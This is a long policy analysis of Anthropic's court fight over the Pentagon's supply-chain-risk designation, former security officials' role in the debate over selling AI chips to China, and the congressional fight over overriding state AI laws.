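| Former national security officials, as quoted by the Society for the Rule of Law | Strike down the designation as unlawful and unconstitutional | The security rationale was a pretext for punishment |
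| America First Policy Institute, as described by Thayer | Uphold the designation | A supplier's control over lawful military uses is itself a risk |

The institute's accountability argument is strong on the question of who should set military policy, but it doesn't settle this case. Congress is accountable too, and it required certain findings and steps before a supplier can be excluded. The Pentagon could also have ended the veto without a designation, by cancelling the contract and adopting a procurement rule like Ball's.

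### The refusal of a stay

Anthropic asked D.C. Circuit Judges Gregory Katsas, Neomi Rao and Karen LeCraft Henderson to suspend the designation while they considered the case. They refused on 8 April, thirteen days after Lin had granted her injunction. In their order in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), they called the legal questions "novel and difficult" and weighed only the harm to each side, without saying who was likely to win.

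The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably lose money it could never recover, but they described this as a "relatively contained" risk to one company. They quoted Amodei's public assurance that the vast majority of customers would be unaffected and his remark to employees that the public saw Anthropic as heroes. They weighed this risk against the burden of making the military keep an unwanted AI supplier during a war. They cited the Supreme Court's decision upholding Trump's travel ban as a reason not to override the Pentagon lightly on national security.

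The judges admitted twelve amicus briefs but cited none of them in explaining their order. They did cite Digiday, a marketing trade publication, on how much the refusal was helping Anthropic's brand. The retired officers had warned about readiness, but the judges counted the military's interests entirely on the government's side. None of the three judges noted a dissent, so Henderson apparently agreed at this stage.

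Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the order "a resounding victory for military readiness", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. The victory was more limited than that, because the judges also granted Anthropic's request for a fast schedule and said the company had raised substantial challenges. But Anthropic stayed shut out of Pentagon work while the case went on.

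The judges also asked both sides whether the court had jurisdiction, whether the Pentagon had yet taken any action the court could review, and whether Anthropic could affect how its models worked, before or after delivering them or their updates. The answer to the last question later decided much of the case.

### The argument in May

At the hearing on 19 May, Katsas brushed aside both Hegseth's insults and the fear that Anthropic could switch Claude off during an operation. He told Anthropic's lawyer to "forget about all the crazy rhetoric" and said the Pentagon would still worry about an unpredictable model, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box".

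Both remarks apply to every frontier model, including those the Pentagon was buying from Anthropic's competitors. Sharon Swingle, the government's lawyer, gave a reason specific to Anthropic. She said the Pentagon no longer trusted the company, which had become increasingly hostile in negotiations and might well announce new red lines.

Henderson, who took part remotely, said little at first. She then said that "for the life of me" she could not see the evidence the statute required, according to Law & Crime, and called the designation "a spectacular overreach". Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* cautioned that questions at a hearing may not predict votes, though in this case they did.

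The judges asked for more briefs after the hearing. On 3 June Hegseth refused to reconsider his decision, and Anthropic filed a second petition, which the court joined to the first. The refusal helped the government, because by the time the court ruled, the Pentagon could say it had heard Anthropic's objections and rejected them.

### The majority's answers

Katsas wrote the ruling of 25 September, which Rao joined. Katsas gave the statute's verbs their broad dictionary meanings. To "manipulate" meant "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and to "deny" meant to decline to grant or allow, as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain requests, so on this reading the company manipulates the product in a way that may deny the military a function.

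Anthropic's good intentions therefore made no difference. The definition, Katsas wrote, "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic could not switch off a model already running on a military system, but that did not help its case either. Katsas wrote that the military cannot use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber", so the Pentagon would need new versions, and Anthropic could train new restrictions into each of them.

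This is very close to Thayer's argument that a supplier can be a risk without meaning any harm. But fifteen days before he filed, the judges had already asked how Anthropic could affect its models. The government's lawyers also filed a brief about four times as long as his, and the judges could read the words "any person" in the statute themselves. Thayer's side won, but there is little reason to think it won because of his brief.

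The majority rejected the procedural argument, finding that any mistake over notice had done no harm. The Pentagon had sent Anthropic its reasons and supporting material on 19 March, the company had replied, and Hegseth had considered the reply and refused to change his mind. Katsas reasoned that Anthropic could not show that an earlier hearing would have helped, since it had already had a hearing and failed. The court rejected the due process claim on similar grounds, holding that the need for speed allowed the Pentagon to act first and hear Anthropic afterwards.

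Ball's group had said that Anthropic was certain to win if Hegseth had not complied by the time of the exclusion. The majority's reasoning largely removed the penalty for acting first. It may also be somewhat unrealistic about hearings, because an official who has publicly denounced a company and cut it off is much less likely to be persuaded than one who hasn't decided.

The group got something close to its fallback request when Anthropic received the written determination on 19 March, a week after the brief arrived. But a court deadline explains the disclosure better than the brief does, because the government had to answer Anthropic's emergency motion by that same day and needed its documents to do so.

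The court accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" rather than use less intrusive measures. The alternative was to examine every possible use of Claude by every prime contractor, which would have been slow, expensive and uncertain. This reasoning is practical, but it would justify a complete exclusion whenever a product is widely used, which is when the requirement to consider less intrusive measures matters most.

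The pretext argument failed because the timing of events did not support it. Katsas agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety and that the exclusion seriously harmed the company. But the Pentagon gave Anthropic a large contract in July 2025 even though the company had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding. The Pentagon also kept negotiating after Amodei published a long article on AI weapons in January 2026, and acted only when Anthropic refused the contract term. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the passage at length.

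Hegseth had also attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "Silicon Valley ideology". Katsas wrote that such language "seldom provides a sound basis" for judging what the executive does, and that Hegseth's underlying complaint was about the contract.

The dates show that Anthropic's advocacy alone had not provoked the Pentagon. They are less helpful for telling whether the Pentagon was reacting to the company's refusal or to its speech, because Amodei refused in public a day before Hegseth announced the exclusion. The former officials theorized that the Pentagon punished Anthropic for defying it openly, and the good relations before that defiance fit their theory quite well.

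### Henderson's dissent

Henderson thought the majority had misread the statute. The word "manipulate" appears in a list with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so she read it as a similar kind of act. From this and the legislative history, she concluded that Congress had aimed the act at "nefarious actors" who commit subversive acts by deceptive means. A contractor that openly states its restrictions and then enforces them does not fit that description.

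She also objected to the consequences. Under the majority's definition, a contractor willing and able to enforce a limit the Pentagon finds unreasonable is certain to be a manipulator, not merely at risk of becoming one. Whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or face the same designation. The definition could reach well beyond AI, since a company that locks some software features until the customer pays for them also controls its product to deny a function. The majority would presumably reply that the Pentagon must still find an exclusion necessary, but that requirement means little if judges rarely question the finding.

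Henderson's reading of the act resembles that of the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who filed in both cases. Two days before he filed, Anthropic had already argued in its emergency motion of 11 March that the act was about hostile states and other bad actors. Henderson may well have found his brief useful, but she did not need it to reach this position.

Henderson found that the statute did not authorize the designation, so she did not decide whether Hegseth had retaliated against Anthropic. Even the judge who agreed with the former national security officials about the result therefore did not adopt their central claim.

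### Why the two courts disagreed

Arguments about foreign spies and hidden sabotage suited the San Francisco case better, largely because the statutes differed. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of § 3252, whose definition it considered narrower. A judge could consistently hold that Anthropic had not tried to "subvert" a military system as an adversary would, but that it did "manipulate" one in the broad sense Katsas adopted.

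Both courts applied the First Amendment to the same posts by Hegseth and the same reasoning from Emil Michael, but they disagreed, partly about what counted as speech. Lin treated Anthropic's public stand in the negotiations as part of its protected speech, while the majority separated the company's advocacy from its refusal to sign. Lin also required the government to prove that it would have done the same thing without the speech, while Katsas required Anthropic to prove that its speech caused the government's action. Katsas saw so little connection between the two that the burden of proof may not have mattered.

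The Pentagon's file in Washington was also somewhat fuller, because § 4713 had forced the department to hear and answer Anthropic's objections, but the underlying evidence was much the same. Lin had given little weight to an Anthropic executive's question about how the military was using Claude. Bot Mutiny reports that, according to press accounts in the Washington file, the company had raised concerns with the software firm Palantir about the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. The majority found it enough that the episode had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

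Lin and the majority disagreed largely about deference. Lin asked whether officials really feared sabotage, and found that their friendly emails and shifting explanations suggested otherwise. The majority owed the Pentagon "more deference" on questions of national security, and asked whether the file could support the Pentagon's conclusion. Officials can pass the majority's test with evidence that would fail Lin's. The former judges had addressed this point directly but did not persuade the majority.

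The judges' own careers may have mattered too. Trump appointed both Katsas and Rao, and both had worked for him, Katsas as deputy White House counsel and Rao as head of the office that reviews federal regulations. Katsas had also led the Justice Department's Civil Division under George W. Bush. Peter Keisler and Stuart Gerson, two signatories of the pretext brief, had held the same job before him, so they could tell him very little he had not already learned there about how an administration defends itself.

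Party doesn't fully explain the rulings, however. Of the four judges who considered the two designations, two sided with Anthropic. A Democratic president appointed one of them, and George H. W. Bush, a Republican, appointed the other, Henderson. The former officials had hoped that their bipartisan list of names would make it easier for a conservative judge to rule against the Pentagon. Henderson did rule against it, but based that decision on the meaning of a verb.

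### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or a bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argued that Hegseth had claimed urgency in a single unexplained sentence, and that the majority was wrong to treat the missing notice as harmless. On due process, it said an American company now "receives less procedural protection than purported foreign terrorist organizations". Finally, it objected that the majority had found no sign of retaliation despite Hegseth's own words.

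The statutory argument has outside support. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's words indicated a different kind of threat. CCIA, a technology trade group that had filed in support of Anthropic, warned that the ruling could turn a protection against foreign espionage into a way to coerce contractors.

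Full courts seldom rehear cases, but Anthropic's chances are better than usual. Obama and Biden appointed most of the D.C. Circuit's active judges. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, points to three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive, and expects it will probably rehear this one.

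If the full court wanted to help Anthropic without calling Hegseth dishonest, it could use the narrow approach that Ball's group proposed in March. It would only have to hold that the Pentagon must normally listen to a supplier before excluding it, and that listening afterwards is not enough. As of 20 November the court had not said whether it would rehear the case, and the designation remained in force.

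## Former security officials and the sale of AI chips to China

Unlike the judges in Anthropic's two lawsuits, who had to explain their rulings in public, the officials who decide which AI chips American companies may sell to China explain very little, so it is harder to tell whose advice they took. Former security officials from both parties have opposed these sales since the summer of 2025, first in a joint letter and then in testimony to Congress. The Trump administration still approved two Nvidia chips, the H20 and the more powerful H200. Congress has come closer to doing what the former officials want, with a defence bill released on 8 December 2026 that would tighten the controls, but many lawmakers agreed with them from the start.

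### Why chips matter and who licenses them

Developers train a frontier model on thousands of specialised chips running together for weeks or months. They then need more chips to run the finished model, a stage called inference. A developer with more chips can train larger models, try more experiments and serve more users.

China has plenty of electricity and engineers but can't make enough good chips. Tarun Chhabra, a former Biden security official, testified for Anthropic before a Senate subcommittee in 2025. In that testimony, *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*, he said the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best and were produced in far greater numbers, probably by a factor of a hundred. He took these estimates from testimony by the Trump administration's own Commerce officials.

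Export controls require a company to get a licence before it sells certain goods abroad. The company applies to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which consults the Defense, State and Energy departments. If they disagree, the dispute moves up through interagency committees and can reach the president. Commerce can also change the rules for a whole class of chips, and Trump has announced some of the biggest changes himself.

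Congress made licence applications confidential and exempted most export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, one of the laws Anthropic used against the Pentagon. A former official who objects to a sale is therefore unlikely to stop it in court and has to persuade the administration or Congress.

### The letter about the H20

Nvidia designed the H20 chip for China, keeping it just within limits that Biden had set. In April 2025 the company disclosed that the Trump administration now required a licence to sell it there, which halted sales. In mid-July Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant the licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the sales were part of negotiations with Beijing over rare earth minerals, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers, former officials press Commerce over NVIDIA’s chip sales to China* (2025).

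Twenty people wrote to Lutnick on 28 July asking him to reverse the decision. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group, published the letter, and its president, Brad Carson, signed first. Nine signatories listed a former government post.

| How they signed | Signatories |
|---|---|
| With a former government post | Stewart Baker, Diana Banks Thompson, David Feith, Peter Mattis, Morgan Plummer, Matt Pottinger, Satya Thallam, Lloyd Thrall, Liza Tobin |
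| As a retired rear admiral at a think tank | Mark Montgomery |
| With a think tank, advocacy group or magazine | Michael A. Brown, Brad Carson, Oren Cass, Tim Fist, Samuel Hammond, Julius Krein, Craig Singleton, Michael Sobolik |
| With a private firm | Kyle Bass, James Mulvenon |

Pottinger was the most senior of those who had worked for Trump. He had been deputy national security adviser in the first term, and Feith had been at the State Department at the same time. Baker had been the top lawyer at the National Security Agency. Thompson, who had served in Obama's Pentagon, later signed the letter to Congress about Anthropic. Nextgov called all twenty "national security experts", although they included a magazine editor and a hedge fund manager. The Hill more accurately described them as a group of former officials and technology policy advocates.

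The signatories first argued that the H20 was not outdated. They said Nvidia had optimised it for inference, which had produced much of the recent progress in AI models that reason at length before answering. They also said it was better at inference than even the H100, which the administration would not let China have. That is correct, because the H20 has fast memory, but it has much less raw computing power than the H100 and is much worse for training. The letter's source for the comparison was a report co-written by Fist, one of the signatories.

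The signatories also argued that China would take chips from American buyers. Tencent, ByteDance and Alibaba had reportedly ordered $16 billion worth of H20s, which use many of the same components and factories as Blackwell, Nvidia's newest line. Blackwell chips were already sold out for months ahead. They added that projected American demand would use 90% of the world's supply of AI chips through 2030. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because London Economics used it in the original study to argue that the demand forecasts were too high.

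The signatories' third argument was military. Under its policy of military-civil fusion, Beijing adapts commercial technology for its armed forces, and the State Department had accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of willingly helping China's military. Finally, the signatories warned that a reversal would weaken export controls in general, because China and the 24 other countries that needed licences for similar chips might ask for more concessions. Former officials had the most to add on this last point, since some had dealt with foreign governments looking for signs of American weakness.

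The letter did not change Lutnick's decision. In August the Commerce Department began granting licences, after Nvidia agreed to hand over 15% of its revenue from the sales. Even a reversal would have been hard to credit to the letter, because John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, had made a similar objection in a letter ten days earlier (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025).

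The day before the former officials wrote, the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2025) accused the administration of using export controls as a bargaining chip in trade talks. They pointed out that, by law, the controls exist to stop exports that would make "a significant contribution to the military potential of any other country".

Chinese regulators then discouraged companies from buying the H20, which achieved much of what the former officials had wanted. Nvidia reported very few sales of the chip that autumn, but the low sales do not by themselves show that the letter worked.

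### Chhabra's testimony and the H200

On 2 December 2025 Chhabra told a Senate Foreign Relations subcommittee that access to advanced chips, and to the tools for making them, was the most important factor within America's control that could let China catch up. He thought China lagged meaningfully only in chips. He said it had added more than ten times as much electricity-generating capacity as the United States in 2024, and that its shipbuilding capacity was more than 200 times larger.

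Chhabra supported the administration's goal of selling American AI to the rest of the world, but he didn't think American chips should fill Chinese data centres. He feared a repeat of 5G mobile networks, when China used foreign technology to fill gaps until its own subsidised companies could push foreign competitors out. He also described the rare earths negotiations as a trap in which America would keep supplying its best technology while Chinese officials rationed basic minerals.

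He asked Congress and the administration to

- resist pressure to export chips close to Blackwell in performance, such as the H200;
- tighten American and allied controls on chip-making equipment, which he called the most durable source of leverage;
- stop Chinese companies from getting around the controls by using chips and frontier models remotely;
- agree voluntary standards for trusted AI with allies.

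Anthropic had an interest in these proposals, since it competes with Chinese developers and buys large amounts of computing power. In September 2025, it had stopped serving companies majority-owned by Chinese entities. Chhabra said the company had put national security ahead of near-term profit, and he asked Congress to consider a similar restriction for the whole industry, which would make Anthropic's competitors give up the same revenue. This interest doesn't make his estimates wrong, and he disclosed his employer on the first page of his statement to the senators.

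Chhabra had served in the Biden administration, but he said Biden had not acted decisively or fast enough, and he praised the controls from Trump's first term. This probably did him little harm, because his new employer needed the goodwill of a Republican government.

Six days later, Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200. He limited them to "approved customers" and required a 25% share for the United States, according to MeriTalk's *Witnesses Warn Congress Against AI Chip Sales to China*. He still barred sales of Blackwell chips, as Chhabra had wanted, but he had taken that position before the hearing.

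### Pottinger's testimony

The Commerce Department released the H200 rule on 13 January 2026, the day before Pottinger was due to appear before the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Responsible Statecraft's *Bipartisan outrage after Trump greenlights Nvidia chips to China* noted the irony. Pottinger now chairs the China programme at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank.

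In his written testimony, *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026), Pottinger called the decision "disastrous" but avoided blaming Trump for it, so a Republican could repeat the criticism without seeming disloyal. He credited Trump with the first groundbreaking export controls, said the president "may not be aware" of the damage, and blamed faulty arguments that others had made to the administration. He suggested that lawmakers contact Trump directly, because in his experience the president welcomed different views offered in good faith.

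Pottinger spent the rest of his testimony on three claims that he called myths. The first was that China had almost caught up in chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had told the Financial Times in November that China would win the AI race, then revised this to say that China was "nanoseconds behind". In response, Pottinger cited an Alibaba scientist who, at a summit in Beijing four days before the hearing, had put the chance of a Chinese company leading the world in AI within five years at 20% at most, because of the shortage of computing power. Pottinger also quoted Chris McGuire, another former official, who estimated that the best American chips were five times as powerful as those of Huawei, China's leading chip designer, and would be seventeen times as powerful by 2027.

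The second claim was that China could become "addicted" to American chips. Pottinger quoted Wei Shaojun, a leader of China's semiconductor industry association, who had said days earlier that China would import technology to catch up and perhaps take the lead. The third claim was that America had already lost. Pottinger wanted Congress to reverse the H200 policy, close the loopholes through which China makes, buys or rents computing power, and press the Netherlands and Japan to match American controls on chip-making equipment.

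He also compared selling the H200 to selling the quiet propulsion systems of nuclear submarines. The comparison is exaggerated, because submarine propulsion has no civilian market and most AI chips are used for civilian work. His evidence about the computing gap is a much better reason to refuse the sale.

Two other witnesses joined him. In *Written Statement of Jon Finer*, Finer (2026) stressed that he was appearing in a personal capacity. He had been Biden's principal deputy national security adviser, so the committee heard from senior officials of both recent administrations. Oren Cass, who had signed the July letter, opened by saying that denying adversaries advanced computing power was a matter of national security, then admitted that he had copied the statement word for word from the Trump administration. The passage comes from the AI Action Plan. Cass listed no government post, so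 evidently a witness can hold the administration to its own text without having helped to write it.

### The case for selling

Supporters of the sales argue that China will probably get chips from somewhere. A Chinese developer who can't buy from Nvidia will buy from Huawei, and each purchase brings Huawei money and experience. Nvidia's position also depends on CUDA, the software developers use to program its chips, because moving code to a competitor's system takes considerable work. A ban therefore helps Huawei much as a high tariff would, by removing its strongest competitor from its home market.

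China's dependence on American chips would also be useful in a crisis, because the United States can threaten to stop selling them only while it still sells them. Lutnick made a cruder version of the argument in July 2025, when he spoke of getting Chinese developers addicted to American technology.

The sales also pay for research. Nvidia earned about $17 billion in China in the financial year ending in January 2025, more than it spent on research and development worldwide. If export controls shifted that income to Huawei, Nvidia would have less to spend on future chips and Huawei would have more.

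Supporters can also answer the former officials on security. China dominates the supply of rare earth magnets, which go into American missiles and fighter jets, so a deal that keeps the magnets coming has military value. The H200 is also a generation older than Blackwell. The January rule requires an outside laboratory to test the chips, limits shipments to China to half the number American customers buy, and bars Chinese buyers from using the chips for military purposes, according to BusinessWorld's *Trump’s greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers*.

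David Sacks was the best-known official to make this case. BusinessWorld associated him with the argument that selling AI chips to China discourages Huawei and other Chinese companies from redoubling their efforts to catch up. He influenced the H200 rule while serving as AI czar, a post he held until March 2026. He also made his main public statements on chips while in office. His best-documented intervention since then concerned the executive order on AI.

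Other officials agreed with Sacks. Michael Kratsios, the White House's top technology adviser, defended the H200 decision on the day of Pottinger's hearing, in the administration's first public testimony on it, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). From outside government, former Republican congressman Todd Tiahrt took a similar position in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), urging lawmakers to keep chip controls out of the annual defence bill to avoid harming the American industry.

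Much of the disagreement is about whether Beijing would let Chinese companies stay dependent on American chips. Pottinger has good evidence that it would not. By his figures, China had put an estimated $145 billion into its chip industry since 2014 and set aside nearly $70 billion more in December 2025. The effort began eight years before Biden's first broad chip controls, so selling more chips probably would not end it. Sacks acknowledged in December 2025 that China seemed to be turning down the H200 because it wanted to be independent. But Chinese companies had ordered $16 billion worth of H20s, which suggests that they would stay with Nvidia if their government allowed it.

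The argument that sales to China fund Nvidia's research depends on whether Nvidia has chips to spare. When it can sell every chip it makes, any chip it doesn't sell to China brings in similar revenue from another buyer. The argument was much stronger for the H20s that Nvidia had already built for China when the licence requirement began, because it had few other buyers for them.

### Whether the former officials shaped the H200 rule

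The administration allowed the chip sales that Chhabra and Pottinger had advised against, but the conditions it set were closer to their advice. The July letter had warned of shortages for American buyers, and the rule required Nvidia to certify that there were enough H200s in the United States before it shipped any to China. The signatories had also worried about military use, which the rule prohibits.

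Congress is a more likely source for the condition on supply. In October 2025 the Senate passed a defence bill that would have required chipmakers to serve American customers first. Nvidia opposed the provision, and negotiators dropped it in December. Pottinger credited the terms to people at Commerce who were "trying to stem the bleeding". He may have known this from former colleagues. His praise may have encouraged the people at Commerce, but by his own account they were already working on the terms.

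Trade talks explain the H20 and H200 approvals better than anything the former officials did or failed to do. Lutnick publicly tied the H20 approval to rare earths, and Trump said Xi Jinping had responded well to the H200 announcement. Nvidia's lobbying is also a plausible cause, particularly since Huang could speak to the president directly. The former officials had no comparable access and nothing to offer in a negotiation.

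### Remote access

Chinese companies that could not import Nvidia's best chips could still rent them from data centres abroad. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

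Chhabra had asked for a similar rule almost a year earlier, and Pottinger had mentioned rented chips in January, so the rule matches their advice well. However, the House had already passed a bill on remote access in September 2024, when Chhabra was still working for Biden, and it passed another such bill two days before Pottinger testified. Chhabra had also wanted to restrict Chinese companies' access to frontier models, but that proposal had much less support in Congress, and Commerce left it out of the rule.

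### From the AI Overwatch Act to the defence bill

Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI Overwatch Act in December 2025, after Trump had approved the H200. The bill would have given two congressional committees 30 days to review and possibly block licences for advanced chips, according to *House GOP Pushes Bill to Control AI Chip Shipments to China*. Mast had written it before he heard from Pottinger, and as chairman he could invite witnesses who would support it. He also had his own reasons for the bill, saying in his committee's *Chairman Mast Delivers Opening Remarks at Hearing* (2026) that because AI helps to improve AI, "the further you get ahead, the further you get ahead".

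The committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 a week after the hearing. The former officials may have helped some Republicans to vote against their own president's policy, but the bill's opponents may also have helped it pass. One source quoted in *House GOP Pushes Bill* thought that a coordinated media campaign against the bill had improved its chances. During that campaign, Sacks treated the former officials' old jobs as a reason to distrust the bill, endorsing a post on X that claimed former Obama and Biden staff were behind it and that Anthropic had hired some of them to promote it.

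In July 2026, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, got the AI Overwatch Act into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). The bill also included two related measures, and China objected, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). By late September, Nvidia and its main American competitor, AMD, were lobbying the White House to remove or soften the provisions, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026).

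Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026) reported that the final text draws on all three measures, which overlap considerably with what Pottinger asked for in January.

| Measure | Main purpose | Pottinger's advice |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months | Stop all sales of advanced chips, including the H200 |
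| MATCH Act | Bring allies' controls on chip-making equipment into line with American ones | The same |
| Chip Security Act | Make it easier to detect chips that have gone to forbidden buyers | Close loopholes, with no particular method |

The most important difference concerns the H200, which Pottinger had come to Congress to discuss. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, Washington could still allow H200 sales to China case by case. For 18 months, the bill would give Pottinger one of the "durable guardrails" he had asked for by writing into law a limit on Blackwell sales that Trump had already accepted in 2025. Neither Trump nor a later president could then drop the limit at will during trade talks.

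The former officials gave much the same advice in 2025 and 2026, but negotiators dropped the main chip provision from the defence bill in 2025 and kept three chip provisions in 2026. The comparison is rough because the provisions were not identical, but something other than the advice must explain most of the difference.

In November 2026, the relationship between Nvidia's Huang and Alice Huang, a former executive of the Singapore company Megaspeed, became public. American officials have accused her of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies, and are investigating whether Megaspeed broke export controls. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the three measures gained momentum as lawmakers responded to these revelations.

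Huang resigned and soon returned after Trump intervened, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang faces a widening probe as livid lawmakers demand answers* (2026). He told House investigators that Nvidia had complied with the controls and that, as far as he knew, Megaspeed had not diverted any chips.

On 3 December Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, told him that if advanced chips were reaching China, "that door must be slammed shut". Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the three measures needed, and he gave it the same day. The timing suggests that Huang's troubles influenced Scott much more than anything Pottinger had written eleven months before.

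The provisions got into the bill in July, before the scandal broke, so the scandal can't explain how they got there. Banks, Mast and Moolenaar had pushed for controls for months, and Democrats had their own reason to press the issue. When Trump met Xi in September, Senate Democrats held a press conference to warn Trump about export controls, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Former officials are most likely to have influenced the bill before the scandal, when they gave lawmakers estimates, answers to Nvidia's arguments and a list of loopholes. But no sponsor is on record as taking a provision from them.

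As of 9 December the House had not voted on the bill. Lutnick was due to give congressional investigators a transcribed interview on 17 December, and Democrats planned to call him again after taking control of the House in January. Lawmakers can then ask him who persuaded the administration to approve the chips, which no published licence decision shows.

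## The fight over overriding state AI laws

Congress can decide whether states may regulate AI, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 against a plan to discourage them from doing so for ten years. The vote followed a one-day campaign against the plan by Steve Bannon, who was Trump's White House chief strategist for seven months in 2017 and now hosts the podcast War Room. Bannon wanted states to keep their AI laws, while Ball wanted Congress to override some of them and drafted a bill to do so.

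### What a ten-year moratorium meant

Preemption is when federal law overrides state law on the same subject. The R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* explains that it is based on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause. Congress can set a floor that states may exceed, as with the federal minimum wage, or a ceiling that they may not. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes AI preemption as replacing state laws with national standards. The 2025 moratorium was unusual by that description because it included no national standard.

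The House version would have stopped states, cities and counties from enforcing laws that specifically target AI or automated decision systems. Shortly before passage, House Republicans exempted state laws with criminal penalties, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. A Senate Commerce Committee analysis concluded that, under this exemption, a state could still prosecute someone for spreading a sexually explicit deepfake, but a law letting the victim sue might become unenforceable.

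Estimates of how many laws were at risk vary. Reason counted nearly 100 state AI laws in force, with nearly 1,000 more proposed. The consumer group Public Citizen counted at least 200, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025), but that count included rules on self-driving cars.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a right-leaning think tank, had proposed the moratorium in 2024. Supporters argued that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies in a race with China and that Congress needed time to write a single set. Manufacturers' and retailers' associations agreed, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *ICYMI*. The argument is strongest for rules on how developers train models, because a company trains one model for the whole country and the strictest state's rules would in effect apply nationwide. It is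 much weaker for rules on how a landlord or a hospital uses AI. The moratorium covered both kinds of rules and gave Congress no deadline for writing the national ones.

### From a ban to a funding condition

The House passed the moratorium on 22 May 2025 as part of Trump's tax and spending bill, by 215 votes to 214 (Hendrix and Lima-Strong, 2025, *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws*). Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, wrote on 3 June that she had not known it was in the bill and would have voted no if she had. That week 260 state lawmakers, half of them Republicans, asked Congress to remove it, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*.

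Senate Republicans were using reconciliation, a procedure that lets a budget bill pass by simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. Everything in such a bill must directly affect the budget, and a plain ban on state laws doesn't. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, therefore made the ban a condition of funding. States could draw on a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure only if they did not regulate AI for ten years, according to The Texas Tribune (2025).

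A large state could have turned down its share of $500 million. But Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, warned that a loophole would also put at risk the $42 billion Congress had set aside for broadband, which would have been much harder to refuse. The Senate's parliamentarian, who rules on procedure, accepted Cruz's version, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium For Now*.

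By 27 June, four Republican senators firmly opposed the moratorium: Rand Paul of Kentucky, Ron Johnson of Wisconsin, Josh Hawley of Missouri and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. Together with all 47 Democrats, they would have just enough votes to remove it. On 29 June, Blackburn agreed with Cruz on a five-year moratorium that would spare laws on child safety and the use of artists' likenesses. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* cites a Politico report that she also hoped Cruz would advance her Kids Online Safety Act.

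### Bannon's campaign

At eight the next morning, Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer who could text Trump directly, phoned Bannon and asked for the first hour of his show, War Room. Bannon disliked the moratorium but needed some persuading, because a deal that satisfied Blackburn had seemed good enough for his audience. Davis told him the compromise was worse than the original. Nguyen reconstructs the day in *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, largely from interviews with Davis and Bannon.

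Bannon's listeners already knew the subject. Earlier that month he had called the heads of the AI companies the "four horsemen of the apocalypse", as quoted in Salon's *Summoning the demon* (2025), and on 24 June Hawley had promised on the show to get the provision removed. On the Monday, the campaign used a much simpler message. Davis urged viewers to call their senators and reject an "AI amnesty" for "trillion-dollar Big Tech monopolists", according to AP's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025). Republican voters knew the word "amnesty" from years of argument over immigration, so they could oppose an "AI amnesty" without understanding preemption.

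Davis says 3,000 people contacted their senators 9,000 times. Even if every contact went to a Republican, each office would have received about 170 on average, which is noticeable but not overwhelming.

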